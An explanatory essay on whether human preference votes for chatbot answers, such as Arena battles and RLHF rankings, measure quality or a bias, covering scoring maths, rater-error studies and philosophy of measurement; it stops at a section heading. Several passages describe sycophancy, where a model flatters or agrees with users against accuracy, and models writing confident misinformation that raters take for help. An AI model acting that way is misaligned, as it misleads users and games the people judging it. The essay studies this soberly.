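# Is pleasing the rater a bias or the thing being measured? Human preference comparisons of empathy, style and helpfulness

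## What a preference comparison records

In a preference comparison, a person reads two answers to the same request and chooses the one they like better. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these comparisons to rank finished systems by how often people choose their answers, and to train new systems to write the kind of answer people choose. The method dates back to at least 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out a way of measuring by paired comparison.

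Researchers agree that human preference comparisons carry information but disagree about what they measure. Rater approval is a person's favourable verdict on a text, given as a choice between two texts, a rating or a thumbs-up. Some researchers treat it as a noisy sign of quality, distorted by length, warmth and flattery. Others hold that approval is the quality, at least for a condolence letter or a poem, because only human judgement could settle which of two condolences is better. A third group counts approval only when people give it under the right conditions. Choosing among these views requires knowing how raters make their judgements.

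### A blind comparison, step by step

The best-known place to cast such a vote is Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types in a request of their own, and the site shows answers from two AI models side by side without names. The visitor votes for one answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps talking to both models until one seems better. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 paper by the platform's designers, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, also describes filtering out conversations that mention a model or its maker.

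Chiang and colleagues asked people to choose between two answers instead of scoring each out of ten. They reasoned that many strangers will not apply one grading scale consistently, whereas nearly anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. But a choice is only relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong.

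The voter also gets very little instruction about what "better" means. Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* asks which response they prefer. In their conference presentation of *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". They illustrated a vote with an example in which the voter chooses a correct, well-organised answer over one based on a misreading of the question. The vote alone doesn't show whether the voter chose it for its correctness or its organisation. That hardly matters here, because both favour the same answer, but it matters a good deal when the better-organised answer is wrong.

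### From votes to scores

A ranking needs one number for each model, and the votes arrive as thousands of separate duels. Arena converts the duels into numbers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a score, s, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If voters prefer A's answer to B's in 64% of battles, the odds are 0.64 to 0.36, or about 1.78 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.58, so A's Bradley–Terry score is 0.58 above B's. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, the gaps add up to 1.15, and the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76% of battles, even if voters have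 never compared the two directly.

Real votes follow this arithmetic fairly well. In the counts that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, and the older version beat Mixtral, an openly available model, in 59%. Those two rates predict that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mixtral 75% of the time, which matches the observed rate. The same calculation, using Mistral Medium as the middle model, predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Llama 2 70B 83% of the time. The observed rate was 76%, though the prediction relies on only 45 battles between Mistral Medium and Llama 2 70B.

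The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and the top scorer may only be the best of a poor field. The basic version also uses only which side won, not why. Further terms can be added, and Arena uses them to estimate how much style affects votes.

### Training a model to be chosen

Preference training adjusts a language model so that it writes answers people are likely to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, from which the model learned to follow instructions. The contractors then ranked answers the model had produced, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. A reward model reads a request and an answer and returns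 a score. In its usual form, which Lambert describes, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with scores attached to single texts instead of competitors. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. The penalty is 0.69 when it scores the two answers equally and 0.45 when it scores the chosen answer 0.58 higher. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model by trial and error towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

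A model trained on raters' preferences should win a preference comparison, and InstructGPT did. The contractors preferred its largest version to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They preferred even a version with a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data chose InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the particular tastes of those who had. Ouyang and colleagues still claimed only to have fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", and they had to test for other improvements separately. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%. Approval and accuracy both rose in this instance, but the 85% preference rate alone could not have shown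 the gain in accuracy.

### Construct, confound, criterion

In psychological testing, the construct is the property that a test is meant to measure. A confound affects the score but is not part of the construct. A criterion is an independent measure used to check the score.

An optician's letter chart illustrates the construct, the confound and the criterion. The construct is sharpness of sight. Knowledge of the alphabet is a confound, because a child with perfect eyes who has not learned her letters will fail. An instrument that measures how her eye bends light can serve as the criterion, because its reading does not depend on whether she knows the alphabet. If a teacher uses the same chart to find out which children know their letters, knowledge of letters becomes the construct and weak eyesight becomes the confound.

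A feature is a confound only relative to the construct being measured. If votes are supposed to measure accuracy, a warm tone that wins votes is a confound, because it raises the score of a wrong answer as readily as that of a correct one. If they are supposed to measure how well an answer comforts someone, warmth may well be part of what is being measured. If quality is defined as approval, nothing that raises approval can be a confound, including flattery. A study can establish how many votes warmth adds, but whether those votes are an error depends on what the voting was meant to measure, which has to be decided on other grounds.

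A published score can be wrong even if quality is defined as approval. Chiang and colleagues found users who typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and built a statistical check to catch such voters. Their votes can shift a model's score without reflecting anyone's approval, so they are confounds however the score is interpreted.

The word sycophancy also depends on a standard. In this field, it means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that seeks human approval "in unwanted ways". *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what users claim, like or believe about themselves when the situation calls for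 correction or resistance. A vote cannot establish that agreement was unwanted or inappropriate, because a flattering answer wins when the voter wants it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an automated grader assess whether the user's claim held up before it assessed the reply, so that agreeing with a sound claim would not count as a fault. Anyone who equates quality with approval has no basis for this separate check, and so cannot treat "preferred because it flattered" as a complaint.

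The results of preference comparisons can also depend on who is asked and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took three collections of human choices and computed how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, for which crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves, 8.6 points in Arena's votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries built to study differences in values. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Arena and Community Alignment differed more when the user had made an invalid claim on a moral or interpersonal matter, with margins of 23.4 and minus 2.3 points respectively. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena visitors pick what they personally like, while the Community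 Alignment setting may prompt people to weigh values more deliberately. They did not test this, and the collections differ in their requests and answers as well as in their instructions. A claim about what "people prefer" should therefore come with a description of who was asked and what they were asked to do.

### Two replies about a sister

Even when the people and the instructions stay the same, "approval" can mean more than one thing. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot that she joked about her younger sister's new job at lunch that day, and that her sister left and hasn't answered the phone since. The woman thinks her sister overreacted and wants to know what to do.

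One reply is soothing: "What a miserable end to a day you had put so much into. It was a joke, and you're allowed to be hurt that she walked out. Get some sleep. She can call when she's ready." The other asks how things looked to the sister: "I'm sorry the day ended like that. Before you decide anything, how do you think it looked from her chair? Had somebody else at the table already had a go at her about the job?"

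Immediate approval is the verdict a person gives right after reading a reply, without checking it or seeing its later consequences. Suppose a hundred people in the woman's position read both replies and 64 choose the soothing one. The soothing reply leads by 0.58, as in the earlier example, and a leaderboard would be based only on that result.

Considered approval is the verdict the same person would give after reflection, when informed and attentive. On Sunday the woman hears from her father that her sister had lost her old job and taken the new one in a hurry, and that an uncle had been needling her sister about it before the joke. When she rereads the replies, she may well decide that the second contained the only question that mattered, while the first helped her stay wrong for another three days. She might equally decide that her original vote was right, because at eleven at night she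 needed sleep more than insight. Considered approval is also hard to collect, because it is defined as what she would say under good conditions, and asking her on Sunday only approximates those.

The outcome is the answer's effect on her beliefs, decisions, relationships and well-being, whatever she thinks of the reply. Ranking the two replies by outcome can give a different result again. Suppose the second reply leads her to ring her sister at midnight to ask about the uncle, and a sulk turns into six months of silence, when a night's sleep would have let them both cool down. The soothing reply then has the better outcome, although on reflection she may still prefer the question. A fully informed verdict might take the six months into account, but she could know how things turned out and still be glad that someone asked her an honest question. Outcomes can also conflict with each other,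 as when she ends up with a truer picture of her sister but a worse night.

An ordinary blind vote is closest to immediate approval. Arena's phrase about fitting one's needs invites voters to predict how useful an answer will be before they have used it. Some voters look things up first, which brings their verdict closer to a considered judgment, but the formula counts careful and careless votes the same way.

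### When the question has an answer

Factual questions leave less room for this divergence. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then asked his readers how they would even tell which was better. He contrasted this with the question of who is president of the United States. The public record answers that question regardless of what raters like. A vote for the wrong name is a mistake even if every rater casts it, and a rater who checks will normally withdraw it. The quarrel also involves facts, such as whether the uncle needled the sister, but establishing them does not by itself decide which reply was better.

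To test how much checking changes judgments, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge a sample of Arena battles. The students did not know which models had written the answers, had a search engine available, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The original voters agreed with these experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of one set of battles and 79.4% of another. The researchers attributed the voters' lower agreement mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That explanation fits the first set better than the second, where one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Chiang and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreement between experts, in about 10 to 20% of battles, mostly to requests that had no correct answer.

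## The case that approval is a bias to subtract

People who treat approval as a noisy sign of quality see a rater as a measuring instrument, with errors that a researcher can find, estimate and correct for. On this view, an Arena voter who overlooks a factual error has mismeasured the answer's quality, which doesn't depend on the vote. The researcher can correct for a bias in the votes much as someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos too high subtracts two kilos.

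### Errors that more votes will not remove

The vocabulary for this view comes from educational testing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick described two ways a test can fail to measure its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or too broad, so that scores also vary with things outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). This irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. An eye chart underrates the eyesight of a child who has not learned her letters, while a reading test that uses a well-known passage gives higher marks to pupils who have read it before. Messick applied these principles to ratings and judgments of performance as well as to written tests, so they also cover a vote between two chatbot answers.

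Messick described construct-irrelevant variance as reliable, meaning it recurs each time the test is run. Random errors cancel out as votes accumulate, but an error that most raters share does not. Jacobs and Wallach illustrated the difference with height in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which set out these ideas for computer scientists. The average of many measurements with an unbiased ruler approaches a person's true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging a thousand profiles gives a very stable figure that is too high.

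The Bradley–Terry formula shows the same thing for votes. Suppose that if voters cared only about accuracy, a correct answer would score 0.58 higher than a wrong one and win 64% of the votes. But the wrong answer sounds more confident, which adds 0.90 to its score. The correct answer now trails by 0.32 and wins only 42% of the votes. After a hundred votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the correct answer might still be the favourite. After ten thousand, it is about one point, and the wrong answer is clearly ahead. A researcher who can estimate the 0.90 can subtract it, as Arena tries to do for length and formatting.

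A stand-in can also mislead when people measure it perfectly. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that patients with greater needs cost more. But Black patients often had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Better cost predictions would not have helped, because cost understated Black patients' needs. On the view that approval is a bias, a developer who trains a chatbot on predicted votes runs the same risk.

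### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for errors of this kind in raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from chatbots of that year. One group of online workers marked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. A separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of material in the request lowered it much less.

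Hosking and colleagues also included answers that the same model had written to a different request. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although a statement's truth does not depend on the request it is paired with. The researchers suspect that workers formed an overall impression first, which then influenced their judgments of particular errors.

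In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, in complex or simple language. They told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

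| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, workers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Write cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Use simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 15.2 |

Workers missed most factual errors even in ordinary answers. When the models wrote authoritatively, workers reported half as many errors as they did in ordinary answers, while the researchers found slightly more. Cautious wording narrowed the gap between workers and researchers to about five percentage points. Complex wording did not make factual errors harder to spot, but it seemed to disguise repetition, which workers reported in 3.2% of the complex answers and the researchers in 15.2%. The researchers' percentages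 are rough because they come from 300 examples across five settings, or about 60 each, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

The second experiment supports the bias view better than the first. In the first, raters had to imagine that they had sent the request and consider how happy they would be with the answer. Someone who equates quality with approval can reply that raters care less about accuracy than researchers do. That reply doesn't work for the second experiment, in which workers were answering a question of fact and could look it up. They did worse when the text sounded confident.

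Assertive answers also received higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or whether raters perceived good answers as more assertive. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, wrote more assertively than other models with similar quality ratings. They took this as evidence that preference training increases assertiveness more than quality, but called it preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

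### Wrong answers and short answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) compares how people judge factual errors and faults of style. In 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors of differing severity, and some imitated an English learner who makes spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind was written at about 100 words and again at about 50. The researchers edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. They then had 377 crowdworkers in the United States compare the versions in pairs, with a 20-second wait before submitting each choice. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 of these pairs.

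Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, the chess version of the Bradley–Terry score, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Crowdworkers rated a full-length correct answer at 1091, a version with several major factual errors at 1025, one with grammatical mistakes at 1015, and a correct answer half as long at 970. At those ratings, the long answer with major errors would be expected to score 58% against the short correct one, counting a tie as half a win. The experts reversed that order, rating the short correct answer at 1029 and the one with major errors at 892. They rated the ungrammatical one at 1108.

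The crowd only slightly preferred errors to bad grammar, since a gap of ten points corresponds to a 51% chance of winning. Inattention explains much of the rest. One answer with major errors advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and take up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Few people who read that would think it sound advice. Crowdworkers and experts also agreed hardly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to rate accuracy separately, short answers with several major errors still scored 955, against 963 for short correct ones. So the crowd was missing errors, not just giving them less weight than the experts did.

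Length is harder to classify as a bias, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. Halving a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with crowdworkers and 133 with experts, so the more careful judges penalised brevity at least as much. Wu and Aji found the preference for longer answers unsurprising, since their criteria included level of detail, but called it "arguably undesirable" because it can favour a long wrong answer over a short correct one. Subtracting the whole effect of length would also remove any credit that longer answers earned for being more informative.

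Nobody seems to have directly repeated either experiment with models and raters from 2025 or 2026, although researchers still rely on the findings. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), for example, warns that crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertive text. The nearest recent evidence is about attention. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of the crowdworkers hired to judge summaries passed an attention check designed to be easy to spot, while the AI models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. The researchers had spent almost £800 on crowdworkers, screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. They concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgments.

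In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) surveyed two decades of criticism of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text. They concluded that human evaluations vary widely and rarely produce replicable results, partly because researchers document them poorly. The experiments above are also human evaluations, so their results call for caution.

### Surge AI's attack on Arena

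Surge AI made the argument most bluntly, in a post attacking Arena. It claimed that voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and pick the one that looks more impressive. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It concluded that no statistical correction could fix a ranking based on such poor data.

Surge sells human annotation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that volunteers' votes are worthless. It did the analysis itself, and its post doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which answer had won. The figure is surprisingly high, since someone tossing a coin would disagree with about half the votes if each were a choice between two answers. The graduate students who rejudged Arena battles for Chiang and colleagues agreed with the original voters most of the time, so Surge must have used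 a very different sample or standard. Its complaint that Arena has no quality control is too strong, because Arena's designers had published their check for anomalous voters.

Surge's two examples are more persuasive than its percentage. In one, a voter preferred an answer that said Dorothy speaks a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at the same depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter.

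### Evidence from questions with answers

Surge could show that these voters were wrong because their choices could be checked against the film and the pans. The two experiments were designed to have the same advantage. Wu and Aji left out the roleplay and writing questions in their source material because people judge creative writing subjectively. Hosking and colleagues dropped criteria they considered overly subjective, such as ease of understanding. These choices made sense for detecting rater errors, but they mean that much of the best evidence for bias comes from questions that are not subjective.

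The evidence still has some bearing on condolence letters and poems. Raters who skim a factual answer will probably skim a poem too, and a confident tone that makes people trust a false claim might also make them overrate trite advice. But a confident voice may be part of what makes a poem good, just as warmth may be part of comforting someone. Neither experiment provides a way to tell whether raters are responding to quality or making an error.

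### Student ratings of teaching

In higher education, researchers did have something to check approval against. Many American universities consult students' ratings of their professors when they decide on promotion and tenure. It is usually hard to tell whether highly rated professors teach better, because students choose their courses and stronger students may choose certain professors. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its core courses. Their data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

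Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus. All students took the same exam, and each professor graded one question for everyone, so a generous marker couldn't raise the grades of their own class alone. They estimated how much each professor added to students' results in calculus and in the compulsory later courses that build on it. They treated the effect on later courses as the better sign of lasting learning.

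Carrell and West ranked professors by students' answers to a question about how effectively the instructor had helped them learn. The ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the professors' effect on calculus results and minus 0.31 with their effect on results in later courses. The professor who came last for later learning came sixth in the student ratings. Students of less experienced instructors tended to do better in calculus itself, while students of more experienced ones did better afterwards. Carrell and West speculate that less experienced instructors may keep more closely to the material in the exam.

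The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. A professor one standard deviation better than average improved calculus results by only about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.6% of the final mark. The estimated link between a professor's effect on calculus and on later courses was negative, but too small to distinguish from chance. Higher ratings on all six questions that Carrell and West reported were associated with worse later results, but only three of the six links were significant at the 5% level. In an earlier version, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West made the milder claim that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. The results also come from a single military academy with strong students and an unusually strict curriculum.

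Even the milder claim is a problem for anyone who trusts approval. These students had sat through a whole course, far longer than an Arena voter spends with an answer, and they were asked specifically about their learning. Their ratings tracked results in the current course but missed the part of learning that shows up later, so in Messick's terms they underrepresented the construct. Carrell and West could discover this because the academy went on to test its students, and most people accept that teaching calculus should leave students able to use it. Researchers studying sycophantic advice look for a similar check in what happens to people after they receive it.

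### What is still missing for empathy and style

The lack of an answer key does not by itself refute the bias view. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that psychologists developed formal tests of construct validity for things nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Two of these tests would suit empathy. If votes measure empathy, they should agree with other measures of it (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different things, such as length (discriminant validity). Neither test is conclusive here, because empathic replies may really tend to be longer. Jacobs and Wallach note that two measures should correlate only as far as their constructs are related. A researcher therefore needs some idea of how closely length and empathy are related before counting a correlation between their measures as evidence of bias.

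Economists face a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay for things that nobody sells. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies their methods to language models. One method is to check whether people's answers change as theory predicts, which is possible even if nobody knows the right price. For empathy, a researcher might predict that a condolence letter will lose votes if it refers to the wrong relative, and that its share of votes won't depend on which side of the screen it appears on. If votes failed either test, they would contain errors under any definition of empathy. Hosking and colleagues used mismatched answers in the same way.

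These tests work only where people agree on what should happen to the score, and they agree much less about warmth and polish. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), on AI systems as judges, formally defines a change to a text as preserving the construct if the correct verdict stays the same. Nobody can determine this from the text alone, because saying that a change preserves the construct already makes a claim about the correct verdict. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example was the ability to communicate mathematical ideas, which might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct of mathematical power. Jacobs and Wallach, writing about fairness, argue that such disputes are about values and that people should openly treat them that way.

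Suppose a researcher rewrites the second reply to the woman who joked about her sister's job so that it is warmer but asks the same question, and the new version wins more votes. To call the extra votes a bias, the researcher needs some reason, apart from the votes, to think the new version is no more empathic. Trained counsellors might provide that reason by judging the two versions equally empathic. But the researcher would still have to explain why the counsellors are right about empathy and the woman is wrong.

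## The case that approval is the quality

People who think approval is the quality would say the researcher has nothing to explain. The woman wanted comfort, she read both versions, and the warmer one comforted her more. If trained counsellors see no difference in empathy between the two, they missed something she noticed.

People who argue that approval is the quality may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them without saying so. The definition claim is that, for some properties, being good simply means being liked. If a reply comforts people, it is a comforting reply, and there is nothing more to discover about that. The evidence claim is that approval differs from quality but is the best evidence of it available. The authority claim is that no expert or company is entitled to overrule users about what serves them. Each can be true without the others. For example,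 a surgeon may know far better than a patient whether an operation will help, which makes the patient's opinion weak evidence, but the surgeon still has no right to operate without consent.

### How Arena defends its voters

Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction the ultimate end-to-end metric in 2024, but left open whether satisfaction is what makes an answer good or only the best sign of it. Arena's later statements don't settle the question either. Two years after its first leaderboard, LMArena introduced itself as a company in a post that made all three claims. It made a claim about authority when it called preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concluded that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress. Its claim about evidence, for which it offered no data, was that the votes are high-quality because unpaid volunteers judge answers to their own requests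 out of genuine interest, and because some of them are specialists whom labelling firms couldn't hire. It also came close to defining quality as approval when it wrote that each model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community".

The same ambiguity affected Arena's main public dispute of 2025. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues criticised the site for letting large developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defended the site's statistics and testing policy and hardly mentioned voters' taste. LMArena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points to a score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It argued that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, not from luck in picking the best of many versions.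 That conclusion follows only if winning more votes counts as improvement. A developer who teaches a chatbot to add headings and compliments may gain fifty points that remain as new votes arrive. The definition claim treats this gain as an improvement, but under the evidence claim someone still has to check whether the chatbot has become better.

By June 2026, Arena had reported more than 82 million votes, which it called the world's largest collection of human preferences for evaluating AI. That many votes would still not remove an error that most voters share. In the same announcement, Arena reported annualized revenue of $100 million, so it now has a commercial interest in people valuing votes, just as Surge AI has an interest in people considering them worthless.

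### Being funny, delicious or comforting

Some words describe things by their effect on people. A joke that could never amuse anyone would not be funny. Philosophers call properties like funniness response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Deliciousness is another standard example. Being square is not response-dependent, because a square box would stay square even if everyone who looked at it saw a circle.

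Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro* helps to sort the two kinds. He asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. People approve of a correct sum because it is correct, and their approval does not make it so. The reverse seems true of a comforting letter, which is comforting because of its effect on readers. An expert who conceded that the letter comforted nearly everyone but insisted that it was not comforting would have misunderstood the word.

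Even for these properties, response-dependence concerns how people would respond in suitable circumstances, so one person's response on a given occasion can be mistaken. A joke is still funny when nobody is telling it, and soup doesn't become bland because one diner has a cold. David Hume's account of good judges was an attempt to specify which people and circumstances are suitable.

Whether the definition claim holds also depends on which property a voter is judging. It fits "comforting" well but doesn't fit "accurate" at all. It fits "helpful" only in part, because advice can please someone and lead her to lose a friend a few days later. Arena voters give a single verdict on all of these at once, so even someone who accepts the definition claim for comfort can't conclude that the winning answer is better overall.

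Defenders of the definition claim must first answer the objection that people routinely separate liking something from thinking it good. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into its method of testing language models, with the example of a reader who dislikes a certain kind of story but recognises that a story of that kind is good. The reverse is just as common, as when someone loves a film and calls it trash. Neither person is contradicting themselves, as both would be if "good" meant "liked by me".

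A defender can reply that these people are comparing one response with another. Calling the film trash might mean that they wouldn't enjoy it a second time, or that people who have seen a great many films would find it dull. On this account quality still depends on how people respond, but the responses that matter include later ones and other people's. This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the link between quality and a vote cast a minute after reading, which is the only kind of response a leaderboard collects.

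### Why quality is not whatever the vote measures

A related view, operationalism, would close that gap by definition. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept is synonymous with the operations by which scientists measure it. Einstein had found that physicists spoke of distant events as simultaneous without asking how anyone would check, and Bridgman wanted to prevent such mistakes. Psychologists adopted the idea. The psychologist E. G. Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. An operationalist about chatbots would say that quality is what Arena's voting procedure measures.

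The operationalist view goes further than the definition claim. If a reply is comforting because of how readers respond to it, a vote is one way to find out how they respond, and it can be wrong because a visitor may press the wrong button or vote at random. On the operationalist view, the result can't be wrong, because quality doesn't exist apart from the voting procedure.

Most philosophers abandoned operationalism as an account of what concepts mean, and Bridgman himself complained in the 1950s that he had created a Frankenstein. If every procedure defines its own concept, a mercury thermometer and an electrical one measure two different things, and their agreement is unexplained. Bridgman accepted a version of this consequence, holding that length measured with a rod and length measured with light strictly deserve different names. It would also be impossible to build a more accurate thermometer,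 because a new instrument would define a new concept and the two would have no shared quantity to measure. Scientists also talk sensibly about the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where no thermometer could survive.

Arena's designers discard suspect votes, which makes sense only if votes are meant to reflect something that a bad procedure would measure wrongly. So in practice, they do not define quality as whatever the voting procedure produces. The claim that approval defines quality can accommodate this, provided its defenders say that quality depends on people's responses and not on the tally.

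### Approval as the best evidence

The claim that approval is evidence of quality is easier to defend, because it admits that approval can be wrong. The person who asked the question knows what she meant, what she has already tried and what tone she can bear, while everyone else has to guess. Fixed tests leave out this knowledge. A journalist quoted by Willison (2024) argued that benchmarks don't convey the experience of using a chatbot, and that "vibemarking" on sites such as Chatbot Arena is a better way to judge new models. LMArena says that about 70% of each month's requests are new, so developers can't prepare for them as they can for a published exam. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast with Arena's founders, Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best test might be to let millions of users try models and vote.

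Lee and colleagues provide a check on this, though with models that are now at least four years old. They had people question a model while working on a task instead of just showing them finished answers. In one task, crowdworkers answered multiple-choice quiz questions with help from one of four models. People who used TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, got 69% right, compared with 48% to 54% for users of the other three. TextDavinci also got the highest helpfulness rating, 4.60 out of 5, so the ratings alone would have identified the model that helped people most.

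In another task, people solving crosswords again rated TextDavinci clearly the most helpful, but it led to significantly more correct letters in only one of five puzzles. In another puzzle, they did worse with it and with a smaller model trained in the same way. Lee and colleagues suspected that people had mistaken fluent, confident misinformation for help.

The blogger Goedecke argues that the problem will grow as models improve. Most people could tell that GPT-3.5 was less clever than they were. When a model is cleverer than its reader, she can't easily tell whether a confusing answer is beyond her or nonsense. If he is right, votes are least informative about the strongest models, which developers most want to compare.

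Defenders can answer that calling approval the "best available" evidence of quality is a comparison, so critics have to name something better. For a crossword, that would be the printed solution, and for a mathematical proof it might be a specialist or a program that checks each step. For a condolence letter, the usual alternative is a panel of counsellors, but the panel's verdict is itself approval, given by people who are not bereaved. The claim is therefore strongest where there is no answer key and experts have the least advantage over the person who asked. Singh and colleagues, who criticise how Arena has run its evaluations, also wrote that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal when "done right".

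When approval is the only evidence, a researcher still has to decide which kind of approval to collect. In a third task, 189 crowdworkers chatted with the four models about everyday social situations and then marked the qualities of individual responses. The table gives the percentage of responses with each quality for TextDavinci and for Davinci, the version of GPT-3 without the extra training.

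| Users' judgement of each response | TextDavinci | Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded human | 93 | 92 |
| Made sense | 94 | 89 |
| Was specific to what the user had said | 83 | 92 |
| Created an emotional connection or showed social understanding | 37 | 24 |
| Was particularly interesting | 36 | 27 |
| Did not put the user off talking to the chatbot again | 91 | 91 |

Users rated Davinci lower on every quality except specificity, yet its responses put them off no more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that specificity made up for the rest. Given the line "I have a cat" five times, TextDavinci asked for the cat's name every time. Davinci asked what kind of cat it was and for more details, though it also replied "This sentence is false." The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The last row is also a coarse measure, because users had to mark only the responses that made them want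 to stop, about one in eleven for both models. When Lee and colleagues asked after each conversation whether people would talk to the chatbot again, TextDavinci averaged 4.09 out of 5 and Davinci 3.80, a difference that could be chance.

Every figure in the table is a user's own rating, so the table compares several kinds of approval from the same people. Results like this are sometimes cited as cases of preference departing from quality, but they are also awkward for the claim that quality is approval. Defenders of that claim still have to say whether quality means finding a chatbot interesting, feeling understood by it or being willing to continue the conversation, and the ratings here point in different directions.

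### Who may overrule a user

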